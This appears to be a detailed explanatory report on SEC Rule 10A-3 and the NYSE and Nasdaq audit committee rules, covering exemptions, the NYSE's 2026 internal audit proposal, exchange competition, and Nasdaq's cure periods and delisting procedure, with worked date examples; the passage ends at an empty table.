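Employees who sit on German supervisory boards would fail the fee test because they draw a salary. The rule exempts them if they are not executive officers and local law, the company's governing documents or a collective agreement gives them the seat. The SEC reasoned that such employees can act as an independent check on management. The same reasoning would apply to employees on the boards of American companies, but the exemption does not cover them.

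A foreign government that owns a large stake in a company can also have representatives on the company's audit committee, with full voting rights. They are exempt only from the affiliation test, and still may not take fees from the company or be its executive officers.

Two further exemptions prevent duplication. A company that must comply because of one listed security does not have to comply again for its others. A subsidiary that lists only bonds needs no audit committee of its own if its parent has listed shares, complies with the rule, and either owns at least half of the subsidiary or includes it in its consolidated accounts. This second exemption helps groups such as carmakers, which often borrow through a finance subsidiary, and General Motors' finance arm was among its supporters.

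But if the subsidiary lists its own common shares, it must have a committee that meets the rule, because it then has outside shareholders whose interests may differ from the parent's.

Directors often sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary. If the parent controls the subsidiary, the two are affiliates, and the second seat alone might make a director fail the affiliation test. The rule exempts such directors if they are otherwise independent of both companies and receive only ordinary board pay from each. The SEC first proposed the exemption only for majority-owned subsidiaries in the parent's consolidated accounts. After comments from companies with joint ventures and more complicated structures, it extended the exemption to any affiliated companies, including two subsidiaries of the same parent.

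### Issuers with no board

The SEC exempts issuers of asset-backed securities because they have no board, and it exempts other passive trusts for the same reason. A royalty trust, for instance, has no directors and makes few decisions. It collects income from oil or gas properties and passes it on to investors. A trust qualifies only if it has no board or similar body and does nothing but hold and administer assets for its investors.

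The SEC refused to exempt Canadian income trusts that own an interest in the company operating the wells. Those structures include an operating business, and the company running it often has a board. Listed partnerships are not exempt either. A general partner usually manages them, so the rule applies to the general partner's board.

Whether an exchange-traded fund must comply depends on whether it has a board. Some of these funds are unit investment trusts, which hold a portfolio without active management and have no directors, so they are exempt. Others are open-end investment companies, which have directors and must comply, even though the two kinds may look much the same to an investor. Two commenters, including the American Stock Exchange, argued that this put the open-end funds at an unfair disadvantage. The SEC answered that the statute covers listed issuers and that exempting these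 funds would be inconsistent with it.

The rule also exempts standardized options and futures on securities. Their formal issuer is a clearing agency, which stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure that trades settle. An investor who buys an option on a company's shares cares about those shares and has little reason to study the clearing agency's accounts.

### What a company has to disclose

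Companies with boards of auditors, employee members or representatives of foreign governments must tell shareholders about their exemption and assess its effect on the committee. Newly listed companies that are using their extra time to find independent members must do the same.

The SEC wanted investors to know when a company's arrangements differed from those of most other companies. It therefore required no disclosure for directors who sit on overlapping boards but are otherwise independent, or for subsidiaries whose parents comply with the rule. Asset-backed issuers and passive trusts also need not disclose, since investors would not expect them to have an audit committee.

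The company puts the information in its annual report and, if it is subject to the US proxy rules, in the proxy statement it sends before shareholders elect directors. Investor groups thought the information would be useful. Two commenters doubted that investors would learn anything meaningful from it, and several others objected to the self-assessment.

The doubts about the assessment seem justified. The SEC estimated that the whole disclosure would take 15 minutes to prepare, which suggests a sentence or two, and few companies will volunteer that their audit committee lacks independence. The fact that a company is using an exemption is probably more useful to investors, who can then look into the arrangement themselves.

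### Companies with a controlling shareholder

Rule 10A-3 has no general exemption for a company with a controlling shareholder. A founder who holds 60 percent of the votes cannot sit on the audit committee, even if he holds no office in the company and takes no salary. If he holds the shares through another company, that company's executive officers cannot sit on the committee either.

At a foreign private issuer, a controlling shareholder's representative may attend audit committee meetings as an observer, but may not vote, chair the committee, take fees from the company or be one of its executive officers. The SEC made this small exception because controlling shareholders are more common abroad and often have a representative on the audit committee. The NYSE and others asked the SEC to extend the exception to American companies, but the SEC declined, saying that it had meant only to accommodate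 some foreign practices.

The rule keeps the founder and his subordinates off the audit committee, but he can still elect every member of the board. He can therefore decide who is available to serve on the committee, and at the next election he can replace any directors who displease him. The directors he elects can qualify for the committee because the SEC dropped its proposal to treat an affiliate's designees as affiliates.

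## What the NYSE and Nasdaq add to the federal minimum

The exchanges' own rules do little to limit a founder's power to elect the board. The NYSE and Nasdaq both let a company go without a majority of independent directors if one shareholder or group holds more than half the votes. Both exchanges still require such a company to follow their audit committee rules, which go further than Rule 10A-3 in several ways.

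### Two ways of writing the rule

The NYSE puts the federal requirements and its own in separate sections of its Listed Company Manual. Section 303A.06 requires listed companies to have an audit committee that satisfies Rule 10A-3. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2009) describes this as incorporating the federal rule by reference. Section 303A.07 contains the NYSE's additional requirements.

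Nasdaq Rule 5605(c) sets out both the exchange's own audit committee requirements and the federal ones, citing Rule 10A-3 for the latter. Under Rule 5605(c)(2), for example, each committee member must be independent by Nasdaq's definition, pass the SEC's independence test, and be able to read a balance sheet. Rule 5605(c)(3) restates the committee's federal powers over auditors, complaints, advisers and funding.

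For most companies this difference is only one of style, but it matters for those that an exchange can excuse from its own rules but not from the SEC's. Both exchanges let foreign private issuers follow home-country practice on many governance matters. For these companies, the NYSE keeps section 303A.06 compulsory and waives section 303A.07, while Nasdaq has to separate the federal requirements from the rest of its list. On either exchange, a foreign private issuer can have a two-member audit committee with no written charter if its home country allows it.

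### What the additions require

| Subject | Rule 10A-3 | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No minimum | Three members | Three members |
| Financial knowledge | None | All members literate, or soon to be; one with accounting or financial management expertise | All members able to read financial statements; one with a financial background |
| Look-back period | None | Three years for most ties | Three years for most ties |
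| Written charter | None | Required; the committee also evaluates itself each year | Required; the committee also reviews the charter each year |
| Certification to the exchange | None | Yearly, from the chief executive and the company | The company certifies that it has a charter and a qualifying committee |
| Internal audit function | None | Required, within a year of listing for new companies | None |
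| Exception for a non-independent member | None | None | One member, for up to two years, who must still pass the SEC's test |

Both exchanges apply a three-year look-back to former employees, so a finance chief who retired last month does not count as independent. Nasdaq separately bars anyone who helped prepare the company's financial statements in the past three years from serving on the audit committee. Both exchanges also disqualify a director who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees and some other payments.

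The exchanges' tests also cover ordinary trade. On the NYSE, a director is not independent if he works for a firm whose dealings with the company in a year exceed $1 million or 2 percent of the firm's revenue, whichever is more. Nasdaq's threshold, in Rule 5605(a)(2), is $200,000 or 5 percent, whichever is more, and applies to the firm's partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers. A director who runs a steel mill that sells the company $50 million of steel could be independent only if the mill's revenue were at least $2.5 billion on the NYSE, or $1 billion on Nasdaq. Nasdaq is stricter with small suppliers. A firm with revenue of $2 million that sells the company $500,000 of goods is over Nasdaq's threshold but under the NYSE's.

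A director who is within these numerical limits may still not qualify as independent. An NYSE company's board must also determine that the director has no material relationship with the company, and a Nasdaq company's board must determine that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment.

Federal law requires a company only to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. The exchanges require some financial competence, but not much. The NYSE lets the board decide what counts as financial literacy and gives new members a reasonable time to acquire it. Nasdaq requires at least one member with a financial background, and a former chief executive with financial oversight duties qualifies.

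The NYSE requires the audit committee to have a charter and dictates much of its content. The committee must discuss the company's earnings announcements and its policies on assessing and managing risk. It must meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, and it must set a policy on hiring people who used to work for the outside auditor.

Section 303A.12(a) requires the chief executive to certify to the NYSE each year that he or she knows of no violation of the exchange's governance standards, or to qualify the certificate if there is one. Section 303A.12(c) also requires the company to submit a written affirmation every year and after certain changes, such as a new member joining the audit committee. Because the certificate covers only what the chief executive knows, a chief executive who has never checked for violations can sign it honestly.

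### Which rule a breach breaks

Nasdaq requires an audit committee to have at least three members, while the SEC's rule sets no minimum size. If one member of a Nasdaq company's three-person committee resigns and the other two meet every independence requirement, the company breaches Nasdaq's rule but not the SEC's. If a member instead stayed on and accepted a $5,000 consulting fee from the company, it would breach both.

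Nasdaq's exception for one non-independent member works only because Nasdaq's definition of independence is separate from the SEC's test. Suppose a head of sales left the company a year ago. She fails Nasdaq's definition, but she passes the SEC's test if she no longer takes fees from the company and does not control it. The board can still appoint her to the audit committee under the exception if she is not related to an executive officer. The exception allows her two years, by which time the look-back period will also have ended, and she may be able to stay on as an ordinary independent member. The company's former finance chief could not be appointed this way, because the exception does not lift the ban on people who recently prepared the accounts.

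An exchange has more freedom when a company breaches only a requirement that the exchange added to the federal minimum. Because the exchange chose the requirement, it can decide how long the company has to comply, and the NYSE may issue a public reprimand letter instead of delisting the company. With the SEC's approval, an exchange can also change its own requirements, but not the federal minimum. In 2026 the NYSE tried to loosen one of its best-known additions.

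### The NYSE's internal audit proposal

An internal audit function gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company can use its own employees or hire an outside firm other than its independent auditor. Rule 10A-3 does not require an internal audit function, so the requirement comes only from section 303A.07(c).

The NYSE had already relaxed its internal audit requirement once, in August 2013, when the SEC (2013) approved a one-year transition period for companies that list through an initial public offering (IPO), a carve-out or a spin-off. Companies that moved from another exchange already had a year, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2013). No other exchange had a similar requirement. Nasdaq proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost, according to Stavely (2026) in *NYSE Wants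 to Give New Public Companies Five Years*.

On July 31, 2026, the NYSE asked the SEC to extend the period for setting up an internal audit function from one year to five. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) quotes its reasons. Newly public companies are busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff. Some had told the NYSE that they struggled to build a capable internal audit function in the first year. Their directors are also often new and need time to learn what the company needs. The NYSE said it still considered internal audit a key part of good governance, but argued that more time would produce a better function.

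The NYSE also argued that investors would have enough protection in the meantime. Companies would still have an independent audit committee, which receives a yearly report from the outside auditor on quality control. Executives would still certify the accounts, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would still require management to assess the company's internal controls and, at some companies, the outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The NYSE also pointed out that Nasdaq does not require internal audit.

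The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, first asked for more time to comment. In its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), it objected that the filing had no data on how many companies the change would affect, what the one-year limit cost them, or how a five-year limit might affect investors. The NYSE had not asked for comments before filing. In September the IIA asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*).

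CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* examined more than 100 comment letters and found that the vast majority opposed the change or had concerns about it. That majority probably overstates how widely people object. Internal auditors stand to lose work if companies can wait five years, and many of the commenters listed in the SEC's *Comments on NYSE Rulemaking* (2026) are individuals, several of whom list internal audit qualifications. But the Council of Institutional Investors, which has no such stake, also criticized the proposal. The one supportive letter that CFO Brew described came from a senior manager at an accounting firm, who thought five years might be excessive but one year was fast.

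The opponents' best point is that the SEC may weaken the safeguards the NYSE relies on. Stavely explains that in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt every newly public company from auditor attestation for five years. Many new companies are already exempt because of their size or status. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, calculated that under the SEC's proposal, about 81 percent of the domestic companies the agency had analyzed would be exempt by default. If the SEC adopts both proposals, a company could trade for five years with neither an internal auditor nor an outside auditor's opinion on its controls. The Council of Institutional Investors thought the NYSE might have reached a different conclusion if it had properly considered this possibility.

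The outside auditor's yearly report under section 303A.07 is not much of a substitute either, because it covers the accounting firm's own quality controls rather than the controls at the company it audits.

*Letter Type A* (2026), a form letter of opposition that the SEC published, goes too far in warning of five years with "absolutely no independent oversight" of a company's internal controls. Rule 10A-3 would still require an independent audit committee, after a short phase-in period, and that committee could hire its own accountants to examine the controls. But the committee would lose a regular source of information that does not depend on the finance department. That is a substantial loss for directors who meet only several times a year, and it would come when the company's systems are newest.

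The NYSE has a reasonable case that one year is short. It has given much less reason for choosing five, and the SEC's rules of practice require the exchange to show that its proposal is consistent with the Exchange Act. Two or three years might address most of the companies' complaints. The SEC can't make that change to the proposal itself, but the NYSE could amend its filing.

It is unclear whether the SEC has decided on the NYSE's proposal. The SEC published it on August 18 and had at most 90 days to act, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). That period ended on November 16. If the SEC opened proceedings by then, it has until mid-February 2027 to decide, or mid-April with a further extension. If it did nothing and the NYSE did not withdraw the proposal, the change counts as approved.

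### Competing for listings

The comparison with Nasdaq may matter more than the NYSE's other arguments. Romanek, in *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*, observes that the extension could make the NYSE more attractive to companies whose choice of exchange is affected by the one-year deadline. The NYSE would still be stricter than Nasdaq, and many of the larger Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway. Richard Chambers, a former head of the IIA, accepts that the NYSE has a competitive problem but argues in *NYSE internal audit requirement* (2026) that five years is too long. CFO Brew quotes him calling a weaker safeguard "the wrong trade". Stavely thinks the gap between the exchanges is a reason for Nasdaq to raise its standard.

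No exchange has much reason to do that alone. It would bear the cost of any listings it lost, while investors would get most of the benefit of fewer accounting scandals. The SEC warned of this race to the bottom in the 1980s. The newest competitor has proposed some stricter rules and some looser ones.

The Texas Stock Exchange was due to begin trading in July 2026 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas Stock Exchange to launch trading Monday*). By September it had its first major corporate listings, and the NYSE had opened a Dallas headquarters for its own Texas exchange (Bennett, 2026, *NYSE president touts Texas' 'pro-business environment' as stock exchange competition grows*). Clifford Chance's *The Texas Stock Exchange* (2026) found that the exchange's numerical standards broadly resembled those of its rivals, and that it was trying to distinguish itself by its approach to governance and the cost of being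 a public company.

In November the Texas Stock Exchange announced proposed listing rules, some stricter and some looser than those of the NYSE and Nasdaq. A company would need an IPO price of at least $8 a share, double what the NYSE and Nasdaq require, and would have to raise at least $40 million, according to Alois (2026), in *Texas Stock Exchange Asks SEC For Changes In Listing Standards*. The looser rules would let companies create a class of shares with extra votes after they list and make more acquisitions without shareholders' approval, as Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026) reports. Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026) describes these looser rules as an effort to compete.

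The exchange says the package will improve listing standards and reduce friction for companies. The stricter parts would keep out very small offerings, which are the most likely to embarrass a new exchange, and would not burden the large companies it wants to attract. The looser parts would let a founder raise money without giving up control and let managers use shares to buy other companies more quickly. As a result, existing shareholders could end up with a smaller share of the votes, or of the company, than they had when they invested. After the D.C. Circuit struck down Rule 19c-4, the NYSE and Nasdaq adopted their own limits on taking votes away from existing shareholders. There is no federal minimum for these limits, so an exchange can propose to relax them.

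The SEC probably has until at least mid-January 2027 to act on the November proposals. The Texas exchange also filed a separate proposal on proxy voting but withdrew it on December 3, according to the title of the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 13.003* (2026).

Competition can also lead exchanges to add rules, since strict rules can attract companies that want to reassure investors. On December 1, 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, announced proposed AI safety standards that would require public reporting and a yearly independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But a company that dislikes the standards can list elsewhere, and the companies that most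 need an outside examination may be the least likely to volunteer for one. The exchange would also have to convince the SEC, and perhaps a court, that AI safety is connected to the purposes of the Exchange Act, which Nasdaq failed to do for its diversity rules.

Competition between the exchanges has so far done little to weaken the audit committee requirements they add to the federal minimum. More than twenty years after the SEC approved them, the NYSE and Nasdaq both still require three members, financial knowledge and a three-year look-back. In 2024 Nasdaq also brought its phase-in schedules for new companies closer to the NYSE's, as Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Corporate Governance Rule Amendments* describes. Investors' expectations probably help keep the additional requirements in place, as does the need to justify every change in a public filing. The internal audit requirement was more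 vulnerable because only the NYSE had one, and it could cite Nasdaq's rules as a reason to relax its own.

The federal minimum is safe from this kind of pressure because it applies to every US exchange, but it is low. If the exchanges dropped all their additional requirements, a company could have an audit committee of one recently retired executive with no financial training.

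## How a breach comes to light, and the time allowed to correct it

An exchange usually finds out that an audit committee no longer meets its standards because the company tells it. Most of the facts that decide whether a director is independent are private. An exchange can learn from a public filing that a director has resigned, but not that another director's wife has taken a job in one of the company's shops.

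### Who has to report a breach

The duty to report material breaches comes from Rule 10A-3(a)(4). The SEC said the overwhelming majority of those who commented on it in 2003 supported it. Commenters disagreed about whether companies should also periodically confirm that they comply. Opponents thought this was redundant, since companies would have to report breaches anyway, and wanted to leave the matter to the exchanges. Two exchanges said they already required such confirmations or intended to. The SEC left confirmations out of the rule but accepted that they could be part of an effective system.

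A yearly confirmation is less redundant than it looks, because the duty to notify the exchange covers only breaches that an executive officer knows about. The confirmation at least gives someone a reason to ask whether there have been any others.

Both exchanges have dropped the word "material" from their rules on reporting noncompliance. Section 303A.12(b) of the NYSE manual requires the chief executive to notify the exchange in writing after any executive officer learns of any noncompliance with its governance standards. Before 2010, this requirement applied only to material noncompliance. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule* (2009) records that both commenters opposed the change. The commenters were the law firm Davis Polk and the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies. They argued that companies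 should not have to report minor or inadvertent breaches, and that investors might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones.

Davis Polk also worried about publicity. The NYSE adds the letters "BC", for "below compliance", to the ticker symbol of a company that breaches its governance standards, and puts the company on a public list. The firm feared that investors who saw the letters would assume that a company with a small infraction was about to lose its listing. The SEC replied that the NYSE's website gave the reason for each entry, and that it was not unreasonable for an exchange to expect companies to report that they had broken its standards.

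The SEC was probably right, at least about audit committees. If companies had to report only material breaches, they would decide which breaches were material, and they have an interest in deciding that few are. A company might dismiss a $5,000 consulting fee as immaterial, even though the federal fee test bars it.

Nasdaq's Rule 5625 likewise requires a company to give prompt notice once an executive officer becomes aware of any noncompliance with its governance rules. A company that wants to use one of Nasdaq's fixed cure periods must give notice immediately after learning of the event that caused the breach (Nasdaq, 2024). These periods run from the event, so a company gains no extra time to find a new director by delaying notice.

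This works well only if someone at the company notices the problem and is willing to report it. Companies usually ask directors about their business and family ties in a yearly questionnaire, so a tie that begins a week later could go unnoticed for most of a year. Sometimes nobody involved realizes there is a breach. For example, a director's law partner might take on a small job for a distant subsidiary without the director or the parent company hearing about it. In worse cases, the people who know are the executive who arranged a payment and the director who received it, and neither has much reason to report it.

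A vacancy on the audit committee is much harder to hide than a member's lack of independence, because the SEC's disclosure rules require a company to announce a director's departure within four business days. The exchanges therefore probably catch vacancies far more reliably, even though a member who isn't independent does more to defeat the rule's purpose.

### The deficiency notice and the four-day deadline

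Nasdaq's *Failure to Meet Listing Standards* rules make the Listing Qualifications Department responsible for identifying breaches. When the department finds a breach, it immediately sends the company a deficiency notice. The notice sets out the facts, names the standard the company has failed, and explains what the company must disclose. It also gives a deadline, either the end of a fixed cure period or the date by which the company must submit a plan. For some breaches, the department skips these steps and immediately issues a delisting determination.

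The company must announce the notice in a press release or on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular filings. It must do so as soon as it can, and no more than four business days after receiving the notice. Mondaq's *Nasdaq Compliance Plans for Stockholders Equity Deficiencies* explains that both Nasdaq's rules and Item 3.01 of Form 8-K impose this deadline. The announcement must identify the rule and describe each specific concern Nasdaq raised. The company may add its own analysis.

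If a company misses the deadline or leaves out required information, Nasdaq quickly halts trading in its shares and may publish the information itself. If the missing disclosure is the only reason for the halt, trading ordinarily resumes once Nasdaq publishes the information. A company can therefore keep trading for months with an incomplete audit committee, but it must disclose the deficiency notice within four business days.

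Investors may hear even sooner. The federal disclosure rules also apply when the company notifies the exchange, as the SEC pointed out in 2009, so a company may have to file a Form 8-K before it receives any letter.

### Extra time for newly listed companies

A company that is about to go public often has a board made up of its founders and early investors, few of whom could serve on an independent audit committee. Rule 10A-3 therefore gives it a phase-in period. One committee member must be independent when the company lists. A majority must be independent within 90 days of the date its registration statement takes effect, and all of them within a year of that date. (A registration statement is the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public.)

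The exchanges also phase in their own requirement that audit committees have three members. The NYSE has done so since 2010, and Nasdaq adopted the same schedule in 2024. The phase-in period starts on the first day of trading, which may be slightly later than the day the registration statement takes effect. If the statement takes effect on March 1, 2027, and trading begins on March 2, the period starts on March 2.

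| Stage | Independence | Size of committee |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | One independent member by March 2, 2027 | At least one member by March 2, 2027 |
| After 90 days | A majority by May 30, 2027 | At least two members by May 31, 2027 |
| After a year | Every member by March 1, 2028 | At least three members by March 2, 2028 |

The company can begin with a single member, who must be independent and have the accounting or financial background that both exchanges require, because neither exchange phases in the background requirement. After 90 days a majority must be independent, so both members of a two-person committee must be independent, while a three-person committee can still include one insider. Nothing in the schedule appears to stop the company from giving that seat to its own finance chief until March 2028, although it would have to disclose that it was relying on the exemption. By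 then the committee may well have overseen the company's first audit since listing.

The independence phase-in is meant for companies new to public reporting, so a company that already had to file reports with the SEC before its offering does not qualify. For example, a company whose shares were registered with the SEC and traded over the counter must have a fully independent audit committee from the first day of listing, but it still has a year to expand the committee to three members.

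The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2024) describes how Nasdaq treats several other kinds of company:

- A company emerging from bankruptcy needs a full committee of three on the day it lists, unless a federal exemption applies.
- A company that a parent sells off in part or spins off to its shareholders follows the same schedule as an initial public offering.
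- A company that moves from another exchange gets whatever remained of its grace period there. If the old exchange had no similar requirement, the company has a year to meet Nasdaq's, but this does not displace anything in Rule 10A-3.
- A foreign private issuer that loses that status has six months to meet the requirements Nasdaq has added. It must satisfy the federal ones throughout.

The SEC received no comments on these changes. It said the schedules made an acceptable, minimal allowance for the circumstances of new listings, as it had said of the NYSE's schedules in 2009. It also noted that they did not change the requirements of Rule 10A-3.

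### Why the SEC allowed cures

In 2003 the SEC thought the exchanges' existing procedures would generally satisfy Congress's requirement that companies have a chance to correct breaches. Those procedures already gave a company notice, a hearing, an appeal and an opportunity to fix the problem. The SEC let the exchanges set the time limits, but expected each to have definite procedures and periods for compliance.

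The SEC did write one specific cure into the rule, after several commenters raised a rare problem. An audit committee member might be a partner in a law firm that does no work for the company. If the company then buys one of the firm's clients, the member fails the fee test without having done anything. The company can fix this by ending the relationship with the law firm or replacing the member, but either may take time.

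Rule 10A-3(a)(3) lets an exchange give extra time to audit committee members who cease to be independent for reasons outside their reasonable control. If the company notifies the exchange, the member may stay on the committee until the next annual shareholders' meeting or one year after the event that ended their independence, whichever comes first.

The phrase "reasonable control" is somewhat ambiguous. A member who accepts a consulting contract from the company plainly has control over what happened, while the law partner in the SEC's example does not. The case is less clear when a member's wife takes a job with the company. He may have had no say in her decision, but he could have resigned from the committee before she started. The SEC's release does not settle such cases, so in practice the exchange has to judge them.

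### Nasdaq's fixed cure periods

Nasdaq Rule 5605(c)(4)(A) offers the federal cure period. Rule 5605(c)(4)(B) adds one for a single vacancy on the committee, which also ends at the next annual meeting or after one year, whichever is earlier. But if the annual meeting takes place within 180 days of the event that caused the vacancy, the company gets the full 180 days.

Suppose the event happens on February 10, 2027, and the annual meeting is on May 20. If a member has lost independence through no fault of her own, she may stay on the committee until May 20. If a member has resigned, the company has until August 9 to fill the vacancy, because the meeting is only 99 days after the event. If the annual meeting is instead on October 20, both deadlines are October 20 and the minimum makes no difference. The table adds two more dates.

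| Event | Next annual meeting | Deadline if a member lost independence | Deadline if a seat is vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2027 | May 20, 2027 | May 20, 2027 | August 9, 2027 |
| February 10, 2027 | October 20, 2027 | October 20, 2027 | October 20, 2027 |
| May 13, 2027 | May 20, 2027 | May 20, 2027 | November 9, 2027 |
| May 27, 2027 | May 18, 2028 | May 18, 2028 | May 18, 2028 |

The time allowed to correct a member's loss of independence depends heavily on how soon the next annual meeting happens to be. If the company's acquisition closes a week before the meeting, the company has a week to act, but if it closes a week after, the member can keep voting on the auditor's fees for almost a year.

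Nasdaq probably had no choice about this. Rule 10A-3 limits how long a member can stay under this cure, and an exchange cannot extend that limit by adding a minimum period of its own. Nasdaq can allow more time to fill vacancies because the requirement of at least three members is its own. Its rule that most of the board must be independent supports this explanation. That rule is not a federal requirement either, and under it Nasdaq applies the 180-day minimum to lost independence as well as to vacancies.

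The difference also makes some practical sense. If one of three members resigns, the two remaining independent members can carry on the committee's work, whereas a member who loses independence and stays can still vote despite failing the federal test.

A company that is running out of time to replace a member who is no longer independent may be able to gain more time by having that member step down. If the member leaves the committee on May 19, 2027, the day before the meeting, the two remaining members satisfy Rule 10A-3, and the company lacks only the third member Nasdaq requires. As Nasdaq's rule is worded, the vacancy seems to start a new period, which would run until November 15. This apparent loophole is fairly harmless because the federal breach ends as soon as the member leaves.

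The vacancy cure covers only one vacancy, and a company cannot use it while relying on the other cure for a different member. Otherwise a three-member committee might spend months with one seat empty and one member who was no longer independent, leaving only one independent member.

### Breaches that need a plan

Under Rule 5810(c)(2), a company may submit a plan to regain compliance if it has two vacancies or if an audit committee member chose to accept a fee. It does not qualify for a fixed cure period in either case.

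The plan is due within 45 calendar days of the deficiency notice, and Nasdaq can add up to five days if the company shows good cause. Nasdaq's staff can then grant an extension of up to 180 days from the original notice, and they must tell the company in writing why they granted it and on what terms. They can also reject the plan and issue a delisting determination. For some governance breaches they may send a public reprimand letter instead, but not for a breach of a standard that Rule 10A-3 requires.

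Suppose an audit committee member accepts a consulting fee on February 10, 2027, and Nasdaq sends its notice on February 17. The company must make the matter public by February 23 and submit its plan by April 3. The longest extension the staff could give would end on August 16.

Oddly, the rulebook sets a later outer limit for the worse conduct: that date is almost three months after the May 20 deadline for a member who lost independence through no fault of her own. However, the blameless member is entitled to stay until May 20, while the company with the consultant depends on the staff's discretion. The staff could reasonably ask why the consultant needs to remain on the committee for another day.

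The plan also weakens the incentive to report early. Its deadlines run from Nasdaq's letter, so time before Nasdaq learns of the breach does not count against the company. A company that waited until June to report the February fee would break its duty to notify Nasdaq promptly, but it could still ask for up to 180 days from the letter's arrival.

### No cure period straight after a phase-in

Before 2024, Nasdaq's rules did not address what happened when a company reached the end of its phase-in period without a proper committee, so the company might have claimed a cure period as well. Under those rules, if a company's registration statement took effect on March 1, 2027, and it still had only two committee members when its time to find a third ran out on March 2, 2028, it could have called the missing member a vacancy and asked for at least another 180 days. With an annual meeting early in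 2029, it might have gone nearly two years after listing without ever having three members.

Nasdaq's policy was already to refuse a cure period to a company that had not complied at any point during its phase-in, and in August 2024 the SEC approved rules that put this policy in writing. Nasdaq argued that a cure period would in effect extend the phase-in. The SEC agreed that such a company did not need more time, given the importance of independent oversight. Nasdaq now issues the company a delisting determination, though the company can still ask for a hearing.

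The rules make an exception for a company that meets the requirement during the phase-in but falls out of compliance before the phase-in ends. Suppose the same company has three independent members by September 2027, and one resigns on January 10, 2028. Nasdaq does not treat the company as deficient until March 2, when the phase-in for committee size ends. The company then gets a cure period, but it runs from the date of the resignation. If the annual meeting is on June 8, less than 180 days after the resignation, the company has the full 180 days, until July 8, to fill the seat.

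The exception seems fair. Without it, a company that had found its third member early would be no better off after a resignation than one that had never looked for a third member. Because the cure period runs from the resignation, the exception also doesn't become another extension. If the member left soon after listing, the cure period could expire before the phase-in did, and the company would have no time left when the phase-in ended.

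### How the NYSE compares

The two exchanges' rules are now similar on the main points, and the federal limit on how long a blameless member can stay on the committee applies to both. One small difference is that the NYSE makes the chief executive personally responsible for reporting a breach, while Nasdaq makes the company responsible.

As the SEC described the process in 2009, the NYSE added a company to its public list of noncompliant companies seven business days after notifying it of the breach, and removed it one business day after deciding that it complied again. If a director's death or illness had caused the breach, the NYSE waited six months after the death or illness before adding the company to the list.

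Under that timetable, if an audit committee member resigned on February 10, 2027, and the company received the NYSE's notice a week later, the company would join the list on February 26. If the member had instead died on February 10, the company would stay off the list until August 10, and it could avoid the list by appointing a successor before then. The delay spares a company some embarrassment over an event it could not have prevented, but the committee remains noncompliant in the meantime.

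## What happens when a breach is not corrected

Nasdaq's staff must immediately issue a Staff Delisting Determination if the audit committee still does not comply when a cure period ends, or if the company misses the deadline in a plan the staff has accepted. The determination identifies the standard the company failed and the date Nasdaq will suspend trading in its securities. The company must announce the determination within four days, the same deadline as for a deficiency notice.

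Trading does not usually stop on that date, because a company can delay the suspension by asking for a hearing.

### The hearing

Under Nasdaq's Rule 5815, the company has seven calendar days from the date of the determination to request a hearing and pay a non-refundable $20,000 fee. If it does neither, Nasdaq suspends trading and starts to delist the company. A timely request ordinarily stays the suspension until the Hearings Panel issues its decision. Nasdaq withholds this stay for certain problems, such as bankruptcy, but not for audit committee breaches.

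The panel has at least two members, none of whom may work for Nasdaq or its affiliates. Nasdaq aims to hold the hearing within 45 days of the request, and the hearing generally lasts an hour. The company must set out all its legal arguments in writing beforehand. It can argue that the staff made a mistake, or it can admit the breach and ask for more time. If the panel is not unanimous, three new members hear the case and decide by majority.

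In a rule filing, Nasdaq (2024) said that outside panels help address the perception that it has a conflict of interest as both a regulator and a for-profit business. This seems fair to a point, because a panel member loses nothing when a company stops paying listing fees, but Nasdaq's board decides who may serve on panels.

The panel can delist the company or grant an exception of up to 180 days from the date of the determination. It can also monitor the company for up to a year after it complies, if another breach seems likely. During monitoring, the company gets no cure period and cannot submit a plan, so any new breach leads to another delisting determination.

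### The appeal and Form 25

The company can appeal to the Nasdaq Listing and Hearing Review Council within 15 calendar days of the panel's decision, for another non-refundable fee of $15,000. Nasdaq's board appoints the Council, whose members include investor advocates, company representatives, accountants and academics, according to Nasdaq. The Council reviews every panel decision, whether or not the company appeals.

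The Council can extend an exception to 360 days. This limit also runs from the determination, so it includes the panel's 180 days.

An appeal does not stay the panel's decision. If the panel has decided to delist, trading on Nasdaq normally stops at once, and the company must pursue its appeal while its shares trade over the counter. If the panel has granted an exception, the shares keep trading on Nasdaq, and the company can use the appeal to ask for more time.

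The Council's decision is final unless Nasdaq's board chooses to review it. Nasdaq then announces the delisting and files Form 25, the SEC form for removing a security from an exchange. The removal takes effect ten days after the filing unless the SEC postpones it. Trading on Nasdaq may have stopped months earlier.

A company that appoints the missing director after a decision to delist must meet Nasdaq's requirements for new listings to regain its listing. These are higher than the requirements for staying listed, so a company whose business has shrunk since it went public might not qualify.

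### The longest path: 725 days

Suppose one of three audit committee members resigns on January 28, 2027, the day after the annual meeting, and the next annual meeting is on February 3, 2028. The cure period lasts a full year because the next meeting is more than a year after the resignation. The table shows the rest of the procedure for this company, assuming that the panel decides two weeks after the hearing.

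| Step | Date |
|---|---|
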